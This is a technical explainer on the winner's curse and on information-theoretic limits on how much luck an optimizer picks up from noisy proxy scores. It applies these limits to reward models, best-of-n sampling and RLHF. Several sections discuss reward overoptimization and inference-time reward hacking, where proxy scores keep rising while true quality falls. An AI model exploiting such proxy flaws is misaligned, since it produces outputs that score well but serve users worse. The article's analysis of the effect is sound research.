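# How the information an optimizer takes from proxy scores limits its exploitation of noise

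## What goes wrong when the highest-scoring option is chosen?

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option in a group to be worth less than its score. It appears wherever someone compares several options on an imperfect measure and takes the top one, as when an oil company picks a drilling site or a software developer keeps the highest-scoring of several answers from a language model. Part of every score is luck, and choosing the highest score favours options whose luck was good.

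Suppose a language model writes four answers to one question, and each deserves 70 points out of 100. A grader's marks are right on average but vary around the deserved value with a standard deviation of 5 points. He gives answer A 68, B 77, C 71 and D 64. Anyone who picks B for its high mark gets an answer worth 70 but believes it is worth 77. If the grader marked B afresh a month later, he would probably give it a mark much closer to 70. Over many such rounds, each answer's marks average 70, but the highest of the four marks averages about 75.

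### The parts of a score

Write the score of a candidate as

s = v + b + e.

The true value v is how good the candidate is by the standard that matters. The proxy score s is the measured stand-in for v, and the choice depends on s alone. The other two terms are errors. Systematic error, b, stays the same when the measurement is repeated, while noise, e, varies between repetitions and averages to zero. These definitions follow the international vocabulary of measurement terms (JCGM, 2012), which defines systematic and random error by how they behave "in replicate measurements".

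We can compare the two errors by supposing that the grader always adds 4 points to long answers and that D is the only long answer.

| Answer | v | b | e, first marking | s, first marking | e, second marking | s, second marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | −2 | 68 | +3 | 73 |
| B | 70 | 0 | +7 | 77 | −1 | 69 |
| C | 70 | 0 | +1 | 71 | −4 | 66 |
| D (long) | 70 | +4 | −6 | 68 | +2 | 76 |

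B scores highest in the first marking because of luck. D scores highest in the second, with 2 extra points from luck and 4 from habit. A hundred more markings would bring the averages of A, B and C back to 70 but leave D's at 74, because repetition averages out the luck but not the habit.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, first described the winner's curse in 1971, after noticing how little the industry had earned on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains their reasoning. A tract holds the same oil whoever wins it, but some bidders' experts overestimate its value and others underestimate it, and the company whose experts overestimate most tends to win. That company then loses money, or at least earns less than it expected. Thaler also describes an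 experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the mean winning bid across 48 auctions was $10.01. The effect grows with the number of bidders.

No rivals are needed. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that a single decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof of two lines, which carries over to the notation above. Let m = v + b be the average score a candidate would get over endless repetitions. Let T be the candidate with the highest score on this occasion, and J the candidate with the highest m. Then

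e(T) = s(T) − m(T) ≥ s(T) − m(J) ≥ s(J) − m(J) = e(J).

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher m than J, and the second holds because no candidate has a higher score than T. J does not depend on the noise, so e(J) averages to zero and the average of e(T) cannot be negative. The average of e(T) is the selection bias, the average amount by which noise inflates the chosen candidate's score.

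The size of the overstatement depends on the options. In Smith and Winkler's worked examples, reprinted by Ben-Haim, the noise is normal and independent across options. With three options of equal true value, the winner's score overstates its value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, with four by 1.03 and with ten by 1.54. Equal options are the worst case, because noise alone then determines which one scores highest. For options with different true values, the original paper's figures were too low because of a simulation mistake, and *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54 (originally given as 0.22), and the highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the overstatement is 0.21 and the highest-scoring option is the best one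 92% of the time. Errors that the options share also reduce the overstatement, because an error that raises every score equally cannot change which one is highest.

Selection bias does damage when someone acts on the inflated score. The choice itself can still be sound. In the example of the four equal answers, B is as good as any other choice, though picking it leaves a false belief about B, and a rule that finds the best of three options 73% of the time is much better than picking at random. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better than the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. A rewrite that is truly worse than the current version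 by one standard error of the comparison passes the test about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain overstates the true one by about 1.53 standard errors on average, so a loss of one standard error is recorded as a gain of about half of one.

Hu and Tang also measured the overstatement directly by scoring accepted rewrites on 600 questions that were not used in the selection. For changes accepted in the first round of a run, when the test questions had not been used in any earlier decision, the measured gain exceeded the real one by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The models were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the results varied widely between tasks, but the direction is what the theory predicts.

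### Reward models, and what counts as a repetition

People cannot grade every answer that a language model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments, and use its output as the proxy score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and its training assumes that people prefer the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In best-of-n sampling, developers then draw n outputs from the language model and keep the one with the highest r. In reinforcement learning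 from human feedback, they train the language model itself to produce outputs with a high r, usually with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. The proxy is rough even before optimization. On new pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues built from Google's T5 language model, with up to 3 billion parameters, matched the human preference 66 to 71% of the time.

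Which part of a reward model's error counts as noise depends on what repeating the measurement means. A finished reward model normally returns the same score for the same answer, so if repeating means running it again, all of its error is systematic. If it means asking the same people to compare the pairs again and training a new model on the results, errors caused by their lapses of attention count as noise. If new people make the comparisons, errors caused by the original people's personal tastes count as noise too. JCGM draws a similar distinction in metrology between repeatability, where the procedure, operators, instrument and place all stay the same over a short time, and reproducibility, where they differ.

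For each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. From each copy they made five reward models per task, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 scorers per task trained on the same data. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one scorer picked the best of n outputs, the others gave its pick a lower score than it had, as the winner's curse would predict. The drop was much larger for scorers from a different copy of T5 than for scorers from the same copy. Two scorers from different copies picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time. Repeating the whole training process therefore shows that much of this error is noise, which a developer who repeated only the last stage would have counted as systematic.

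Some errors remained whichever seed was used. For instance, assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and all the scorers rated these answers highly. Because the scorers shared their preference data, a quirk of those labels would be part of b throughout this experiment, and only fresh labels could move it into e.

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use the same convention that the signal in a dataset is whatever a replication would preserve and the noise is whatever would change. Under this definition, a limit on luck protects only against errors that would change in the chosen kind of replication. Systematic error can mislead a choice even without luck. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model fits its data almost perfectly but still overestimates the option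 it ranks highest, even when separate data are set aside to check it.

The literature on language models does not always distinguish the two. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) say that best-of-n sampling suffers from the winner's curse. They show that true value can rise with n and then fall while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimization. But their proxy is a fixed function that gives each output one number, so if repetition means scoring the same output again, its error is all b. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates the two more strictly. He uses "overfitting" when a model does worse on fresh data for the same task, and "over-optimization" when the metric itself "was never quite right".

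### Measuring dependence on luck

To say how strongly a choice depends on noise one needs a unit, and information theory supplies it. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits, so the fair coin has 0.69 nats.

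Mutual information is how much knowing one random quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If she always reports correctly, her report carries 1 bit about the coin. If she ignores the coin and says whatever comes into her head, it carries 0. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits remains after each report, and the report carries 0.53 bits (0.37 nats).

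The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution Q has moved from another, P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

Bending a fair coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is 0.53 bits. This equals the mutual information between the unreliable friend's report and the coin, because her report of heads also shifts the odds from 50–50 to 90–10, and mutual information is the average of such divergences over her possible reports. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the divergence of the fair coin from the bent one is 0.74 bits. For a language model, P is the distribution of its original outputs and Q is the distribution after selection or training. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback grows with the divergence of Q from P.

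The same arithmetic applies to the grader. Let T again be the winning candidate. With v and b fixed, the scores vary only because of noise, so any information T carries about the scores is information about the noise. Russo and Zou call the mutual information between T and the scores the information usage of the choice. When the scores fully determine the choice, information usage equals the entropy of T. Four equal answers each win a quarter of the time, so choosing the highest score uses 2 bits (1.39 nats). Choosing at random, regardless of score, uses none, and tossing a coin between the two highest-scoring answers uses 1 bit.

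A choice takes less information from the noise when the options differ in true value. Among three equal options, the winner's identity has an entropy of about 1.6 bits, and its score is inflated by 0.85 standard deviations. If the true values are three standard deviations apart, the best option wins 98% of the time, the entropy falls below 0.2 bits and, by Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the inflation falls to 0.07. In this example, the inflation shrinks along with the information that the choice takes from the noise. Russo and Zou proved that information usage and the spread of the noise together set a ceiling on the inflation, whatever rule made the choice.

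## Why does using few bits of the scores limit the luck a choice can pick up?

The ceiling that Russo and Zou proved has a short formula. Let I be the information usage of the choice, in nats, and suppose that the noise in every candidate's score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. Then

|E[e(T)]| ≤ σ√(2I),

where E stands for the average over repetitions of the measurement. The left-hand side is the size of the selection bias. With I in bits, the ceiling is about 1.18σ√I, so a choice that uses 1 bit can gain at most 1.18σ from luck on average, and a choice that uses 4 bits at most 2.35σ.

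Noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Formally, the error e must satisfy E[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. The exponential magnifies large errors, so the inequality holds only if they are rare. Normal noise with standard deviation σ meets the condition with equality, and noise confined to an interval of width w meets it with σ = w/2. A grader who marks out of 100 therefore meets it with σ = 50 however he marks, but if his errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5, then σ = 5 and the limit on luck is ten times lower.

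The theorem holds for any way of choosing, including a committee's argument or a hunch, and it holds even if the noise in different candidates' scores is correlated. The number of candidates does not appear in it.

Suppose a grader scores a million equally good answers with normal noise of standard deviation σ, and an assistant must choose one after seeing only a three-bit message from him. Processing a message cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so her choice uses at most 3 bits (2.08 nats) of information about the scores, and the average error in the chosen answer's score is at most 2.04σ. Three bits allow only eight messages, so if she decides beforehand which answer goes with each message, she can choose from only eight of the million answers. The largest error among eight answers averages 1.42σ, compared with about 4.9σ among a million.

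The limit depends on how many bits of the scores the choice uses, and a single score can carry many bits. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an analyst who needs only two questions to overfit completely. The exact answer to the first question happens to encode the whole dataset in its last digits. The analyst then asks what share of the population matches a record in the dataset. The share is 100% in the data but close to zero in a large, varied population. Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, limits the bias of repeated analyses by first limiting the mutual information between the data and the answers.

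### The proof

Consider two ways of keeping a record. In the first, the grader marks the answers, someone chooses one in the light of the marks, and a clerk writes down the choice together with the noise in every mark. In the second, the choice comes about in the same way, but the clerk writes down the noise from a separate, independent marking. Let P be the probability distribution of the clerk's records in the first case, and Q the distribution in the second. Every choice is as frequent under Q as under P, and so is every pattern of noise, but Q lacks any link between the two. The mutual information between choice and noise is the KL divergence of P from Q:

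I = KL(P‖Q).

Under Q, the noise of the chosen answer averages zero, because a fresh marking is independent of the choice. Under P, it averages B, the selection bias. We still need to show that two distributions with a small KL divergence cannot give very different averages.

The tool for this is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function F of the records,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[F] − log E_Q[exp(F)],

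where the subscripts show which distribution the average is over. To prove it, multiply each probability in Q by exp(F) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1, which gives a new distribution R. By the definition of KL divergence, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side equals KL(P‖R), and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now let F be λe(T), the noise of the chosen answer multiplied by a free number λ. Then E_P[F] = λB. Under Q the noise is independent of the choice, so the sub-Gaussian condition applies to whichever answer T happens to be, and E_Q[exp(F)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2). Putting these into the inequality gives

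I ≥ λB − λ²σ²/2.

This holds for every λ, so we can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side largest. The right-hand side is a downward parabola in λ that peaks at λ = B/σ², where it equals B²/(2σ²). Hence I ≥ B²/(2σ²), and rearranging gives |B| ≤ σ√(2I). Xu and Raginsky (2017) gave the argument in this form in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. Russo and Zou apply the same inequality to each candidate separately and then average.

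The result also implies that a choice must use at least k²/2 nats to inflate the chosen score by k standard deviations on average. That is 0.7 bits for one standard deviation, 2.9 bits for two and 6.5 bits for three. The requirement grows with the square of k because the chance that a normal error exceeds kσ falls roughly as exp(−k²/2). Finding such an error therefore means searching through roughly exp(k²/2) candidates, and naming one candidate among that many takes k²/2 nats.

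### From a choice made in advance to picking the maximum

Someone who picks an answer before the marking uses no information from the marks, so the selection bias is zero. The bias is also zero if they choose B because of its first mark but report its mark from an independent second marking. Only information about the noise in the reported score matters, and the first mark contains none about the noise in the second.

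Russo and Zou give a less obvious case of zero information usage. Biologists often measure many markers in blood samples, discard those that hardly vary between people, and report the averages of the rest. Suppose a biologist keeps only the marker with the highest variance. His choice depends heavily on the data, but if the measurements are independent and normal, each marker's sample variance is independent of its sample average, so I = 0 and the reported average has no selection bias.

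At the other extreme, suppose that n candidates are equally good, their scores contain independent normal noise, and the highest score wins. Each candidate wins with probability 1/n, so I = log n and the ceiling is σ√(2 log n). For ten candidates, the ceiling is 2.15σ and the inflation is 1.54σ. The ratio of inflation to ceiling approaches 1 as n grows, so no lower ceiling that depends only on σ and I could hold in general.

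A random pick from the k best scores lies between the extremes. The winner's identity still has an entropy of log n, but log k of that uncertainty remains even when all the scores are known, so information usage is log n − log k = log(n/k). This depends only on the ratio of n to k, so a random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 has the same ceiling as the single best of 100, which is 3.03σ.

Russo and Zou show that this ceiling is also nearly exact when n/k is large. If we split the 1,000 candidates into ten groups of 100, the best of each group has an average error of 2.51σ. The ten best overall must average at least that much, so the inflation for a random pick from the top 10 lies between 2.51σ and 3.03σ.

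For the four equal answers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the theorem compares with the true averages as follows.

| Rule | Information usage | Ceiling on inflation | Actual average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer named before the marking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss between the two highest marks | 1 bit | 5.9 points | 3.3 points |
| The highest mark | 2 bits | 8.3 points | 5.1 points |

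With so few candidates the ceiling is well above the truth, though it ranks the three rules correctly.

### Why real differences between candidates help

As in the example of the three options, information usage and inflation both shrink when the candidates differ in true value. Russo and Zou simulated this with 1,000 candidates whose scores had independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. All had a true value of zero except one, whose value they raised from 1 to 4. They picked the highest score and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. As that value rose, the information usage (here the entropy of the winner's identity), the ceiling and the actual bias all fell.

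With 1,000 equal candidates, the entropy is 6.9 nats and the ceiling on luck is 3.72σ. If one candidate wins 90% of the time and the other 999 share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.02 nats and the ceiling is 1.43σ. If that candidate wins 99% of the time, the ceiling is 0.50σ. In the formula, lasting differences in systematic error have the same effect as differences in true value. A grader who always adds 40 points to long answers will pick a long answer almost every time, so he uses little information about the noise, but his 40-point error remains.

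Information usage therefore depends on the true values, which the person choosing does not know. One can safely assume it is log n, the most that any choice among n candidates can use, or one can estimate it. Russo and Zou estimated it for least angle regression, a method that builds a prediction formula by adding one feature at a time. They ran the method on 100 data points with 1,000 features, 20 of which had real effects, and estimated its information usage by bootstrapping, which means rerunning the method on resampled data. Information usage and bias were both lower when the real effects were stronger, and both fell per feature as the method added more features.

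### How loose the ceiling can be

The theorem counts information about all the scores, but only information about the chosen candidate's own score can inflate that score. Russo and Zou give the example of a rule that uses the first candidate's score as a random number generator. If the score falls in the lowest part of its range, the rule picks the second candidate, if it falls in the next part, the third, and so on. The first score determines the choice completely, so with n candidates the information usage is log(n−1), which grows without limit as n increases. But the first score is independent of the noise in the others, so the selection bias is zero. For such cases, they suggest working directly with the divergences for single candidates, from which their proof starts.

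For picking the highest score, they also proved a limit from below. If the noise is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, then whatever the candidates' true values,

H(T)/8 − 2.5 ≤ E[e(T)²] ≤ 10H(T) + 1.5,

where H(T) is the entropy of the winner's identity. So the average squared error of the winning score rises in proportion to the entropy, and no arrangement of true values can combine high entropy with small errors. To see why, suppose that one candidate always scores exactly x and a second has a true value of zero and normal noise. When x is large, the second candidate wins with a probability of roughly exp(−x²/2), and its error is then at least x. The rarer its win, the more luck the win required.

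The result shows how error grows with information, but its constants are too crude to give a useful number for a choice among ten or a thousand candidates. The lower limit is above zero only if the entropy exceeds 20 nats (29 bits), which would take a choice among about half a billion equally likely candidates.

A limit on the average error also doesn't rule out large positive and negative errors that cancel. Russo and Zou showed that the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is at most σ + 36σ√(2I), which comes to 61σ for the best of four equal answers. Xu and Raginsky lowered this limit to σ√(2(I + log 2)), or 2.04σ in the same example. The extra log 2 is one bit, which is enough to record whether the error was positive or negative.

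The basic theorem can be extended to candidates with different noise parameters by replacing σ with the root mean square of the parameters of the candidates that the rule actually chooses. Picking the highest score favours candidates with noisy scores, so this average is usually nearer the top of the range. For example, a grader who marks short answers carefully and long ones erratically will often choose a long one, so the limit depends mostly on how erratic his marking of long answers is.

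The other extension covers tails somewhat heavier than normal, such as those of an exponential distribution. If the sub-Gaussian condition holds only for λ between −1/c and 1/c, the ceiling on the bias becomes cI + σ²/(2c). This ceiling grows in proportion to I, while the original grew with its square root. The bias can grow this fast because the chance of an exponential error larger than k falls only as exp(−k), so selecting an error of size k takes about k nats instead of k²/2. Russo and Zou proved that for exponential noise and a rule that picks among the scores above a high threshold, the bias is at least half the entropy of the choice.

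### Scores that are averages

Many scores are averages over M data points, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. If the points are independent and the noise at each one is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then the noise in the average has the parameter σ/√M, and the ceiling becomes

σ√(2I/M).

Suppose a developer tries 32 prompts on the same 400 questions and keeps the prompt with the most correct answers. Each question scores 0 or 1, so σ is at most ½, and the choice uses at most log 32 = 3.47 nats of information from the scores. On average, the winning prompt's accuracy on these questions therefore exceeds its accuracy on new questions of the same kind by at most 6.6 percentage points. The limit on information grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so a developer who doubles the number of questions can square the number of prompts without raising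 this bound. With 1,024 prompts and 800 questions, the bound is again 6.6 points.

### When the chosen thing is a trained model

Training a model is also a choice based on scores. The candidates are the model's possible parameter settings, and the score of each is its training loss, the average error on M training examples. Lower scores are better here, so luck makes the chosen model's training loss too low. The average difference between its loss on new examples and its training loss is the generalization error.

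Let S be the training set and W the model that comes out. Xu and Raginsky proved that if the loss of every possible model on a random example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|generalization error| ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/M),

where I(S;W) is the mutual information between the training set and the trained model. Russo and Zou had assumed a finite list of candidates, whereas this version allows infinitely many. It replaces information about the training losses with information about the training data, which can only be larger, because the data determine the losses. The two are equal if the training procedure uses the data only through the losses. Xu and Raginsky accept the larger quantity because it is much easier to calculate.

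If there are only k possible models, I(S;W) is at most log k. For classifiers with fixed inputs and noisy labels, Russo and Zou connect information to an older measure of overfitting, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a family with VC dimension d and M ≥ d training examples, training takes at most about d log(eM/d) of information from the labels, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The information can be far smaller, because it depends on the data and the training procedure, while the VC dimension depends only on the family.

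KL divergence gives another way to limit the information. For any distribution Q over models chosen before seeing the data, I(S;W) is at most the average KL divergence between Q and the distribution from which training draws its model, so training that stays close to Q takes little information from the data. Xu and Raginsky found that the Gibbs algorithm minimizes the training loss plus 1/β times this divergence. It draws each model w with a probability proportional to Q(w)exp(−βL(w)), where L(w) is the model's training loss. The penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form, with the language model's outputs in place of models and its original output distribution in place of Q.

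The Gibbs algorithm also shows that a general theorem can give a much looser limit than a specialized argument. For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky's theorem limits the algorithm's generalization error to √(β/M), but a specialized argument that they cite limits it to β/(2M). With β = 10 and M = 1,000 training examples, the limits are 0.1 and 0.005.

### Refinements, and cases where the bound is empty

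A choice among n outputs can never use more than log n nats, so the bound is always finite. For a trained model with continuous parameters, the bound can be infinite. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution from M observations. The best fit is the sample average, a continuous quantity that the data determine exactly, so I(S;W) is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. The squared-error loss in this example also violates the sub-Gaussian condition. Yet the sample average hardly overfits. If each of d coordinates has variance 1, the generalization error is exactly 2d/M, which is 0.02 for one coordinate and 100 observations.

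Bu and colleagues solve the problem by measuring the information that the model W contains about each training example Z separately. Their bound averages √(2σ²I(W;Z)) over the examples. A sample average of 100 observations mixes each one with 99 others, so it contains only 0.005 nats of information about any single observation. When the examples are independent, this bound is never worse than Xu and Raginsky's. Bu and colleagues also extend it to losses such as the squared error.

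A finite bound can still shrink much more slowly than the true error. In *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) point out that in the same example, the single-example bound shrinks as 1/√M, while the true error shrinks as 1/M. With a hundred times more data, the true error falls by a factor of 100 but the bound falls only by a factor of 10, because the bound uses the square root of the mutual information. Under an extra condition on the losses, they derive bounds in which the mutual information directly determines how fast the bound shrinks.

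Conditional mutual information, introduced in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), is another way to remove the infinite values. The setup has 2M examples in M pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information measures how much the trained model reveals about the tosses to someone who knows all 2M examples. This is at most one bit per toss, however many digits the model's parameters have. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) tightens the resulting bound by looking at random subsets of the tosses, and *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) combines the conditional approach with the single-example one. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) compares how tight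 these bounds are. Some of its rankings hold in general, and others rest on worked examples.

Even a bound based on conditional information can be too loose to be useful. If a model memorizes its training set, an observer can work out every coin toss from the model, so the conditional information is M bits, or 0.69M nats. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is then √(2 × 0.69) = 1.18, but two losses in that range can never differ by more than 1.

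## How much luck does best-of-n sampling pick up?

Best-of-n sampling picks up at most σ√(2 log n) of luck, and usually much less when the outputs differ in true value. We can calculate the luck exactly when both the values and the noise are normal.

### When value and noise are both normal

Suppose that the true values of a language model's answers to a question are normal with variance τ². The reward model's scores add independent normal noise with variance σ² and no systematic error, so the scores have variance τ² + σ². Let m_n be the average of the largest of n independent standard normal numbers. On average, the winning score then exceeds the mean score by

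m_n√(τ² + σ²).

To find how much of this is real, measure v and s from their means and let w = τ²/(τ² + σ²). With this weight, the remainder v − ws is uncorrelated with the score, and for jointly normal quantities that means it is independent of the score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the winner's remainder averages zero, like any other answer's. The winner's true value therefore rises by w times the rise in its score, and noise supplies the rest:

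real gain = m_n τ²/√(τ² + σ²), luck = m_n σ²/√(τ² + σ²).

For τ = σ = 1, the figures are as follows.

| n | m_n | Rise in score | Real gain | Luck | Ceiling on luck, σ√(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.88 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.72 |

If a grader's errors and the deserved marks both have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 64 answers gets a mark about 16.6 points above the average. The answer deserves half of those points, and the other 8.3 come from luck. The upper bound on the points from luck is 14.4.

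The share of the rise that is luck, σ²/(τ² + σ²), does not depend on n. It is 80% if the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values and 20% if it has half. More samples therefore add luck and true value in a constant ratio, but each extra sample adds less of both. In the table, going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.52 to the true value, going from 16 to 64 adds 0.41, and going from 64 to 1,024 adds only 0.64.

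### Independent noise never makes the choice worse than random

A weaker guarantee holds without normality. If the noise has the same distribution for every output and does not depend on the output's true value, then for any n, the output that best-of-n sampling picks is on average at least as good as one picked at random.

To prove it, let p(v) be the chance that an output of true value v beats its n − 1 rivals. If we raise v and leave all the noise and the rivals alone, the output's score goes up, so it still wins wherever it won before and may win elsewhere too. Hence p(v) never falls as v rises. By symmetry p(v) averages 1/n, and the winner's average true value is nE[v p(v)]. The gain over a random pick is therefore

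E[v(T)] − E[v] = n(E[v p(v)] − E[v]E[p(v)]) = n Cov(v, p(v)).

If two independent outputs have values v and v′, the product (v − v′)(p(v) − p(v′)) is never negative, because the output with the higher value has at least as high a chance of winning. The product averages 2Cov(v, p(v)), so the covariance cannot be negative either.

The proof compares best-of-n only with a random pick, so it doesn't show that more samples always help. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out when they do, for true values in a limited range. Suppose good answers are worth 1, bad ones are worth 0, and some answer scores 10. A good answer needs an error of 9 to get that score, and a bad one needs an error of 10. Under standard normal noise, the error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely, so the answer is almost certainly good, and the winner's true value keeps rising with n. Under Laplace noise,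 which has exponential tails, the likelihood ratio is 2.7 however high the score, so the winner's true value rises and then levels off. If the density of the noise falls only as the fourth power of the error, the ratio is 1.5 at a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100. Very high scores then carry almost no information about quality, and as n grows the winner's true value falls back to that of a random pick.

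In simulations with up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues found this rise and fall at every level of correlation they tried when the noise followed Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which gives tails closer to normal, the true value was still rising at 512 samples. Student's t noise has power-law tails, so it is not sub-Gaussian and the ceiling σ√(2 log n) does not apply to it.

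Best-of-n can do worse than picking at random if the noise depends on the true value. Suppose half of the answers are good (worth 1), with noise of standard deviation 1, and half are bad (worth 0), with noise of standard deviation 3. A bad answer scores above 6 about 2% of the time, and a good one less than once in a million times, so the highest-scoring of 64 answers is almost always bad. Gui and colleagues proved more generally that, with normal noise, the winner's true value approaches whichever value has the noisiest scores as n grows. A limit on luck does not prevent this, because it limits how much the winning score is inflated, not how far the true value drops.

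### How far best-of-n moves the output distribution

Experiments usually measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence of the selected outputs from the model's original ones. For best-of-n we can derive it exactly. Let U be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. That output wins if its n − 1 rivals all score lower, which has probability U^(n−1), and it could be any one of the n samples. The distribution of winners is therefore the original distribution multiplied by nU^(n−1), the form given in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

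KL = log n + (n − 1)E[log U].

For a random output, U is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's U is the largest of n such numbers, so it falls below u with probability uⁿ. Then −log U exceeds x with probability exp(−nx), which makes it an exponential variable with mean 1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) for n = 4, 3.17 nats (4.58 bits) for n = 64 and 5.93 nats (8.56 bits) for n = 1,024.

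The formula gives (n − 1)/n nats less than log n, a gap of nearly 1 nat when n is large. When the outputs are equally good, choosing one uses log n nats of information about the noise. Of these, (n − 1)/n nats are information that the other n − 1 outputs scored lower, which cannot inflate the winner's score. The KL divergence is the remaining information, which is about the winner's own score.

In a post on measuring Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target), OpenAI compares best-of-n with picking from the top 1/n of the distribution. Such a pick has a KL divergence of exactly log n from the original distribution. Best-of-n has a slightly smaller divergence because, for large n, its winner falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

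The KL divergence gives a tighter ceiling on luck. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) applies the inequality behind Russo and Zou's theorem to the selected outputs. It shows that if true values are normal with standard deviation τ, no selection method can raise the average true value by more than τ√(2KL). The same argument, applied to noise with standard deviation σ, limits luck to σ√(2KL). For the best of four equally good answers, scored with a noise standard deviation of 5 points, this lowers the ceiling from 8.3 points to 5.6, and the true inflation is 5.1.

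The new ceiling is looser when the outputs differ in value, because part of the KL divergence goes into finding better outputs. For τ = σ = 1 and n = 64, the ceiling is 2.52 and the luck is 1.66. A gain of k standard deviations requires at least k²/2 nats, so the luck accounts for at least 1.37 of the 3.17 nats, and the real gain for at least another 1.37.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had treated as exact, is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-n sampling doesn't change its output distribution, so the KL divergence is zero for any n.

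Best-of-n is a weak optimizer because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. According to OpenAI's post, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

### The early experiments

Best-of-n improved answers more than reinforcement learning did in *WebGPT* (2021). Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to search the web and write referenced answers to questions from a Reddit forum, first by imitating human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. With the largest version (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. For answers from reinforcement learning against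 the same reward model, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods added little. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

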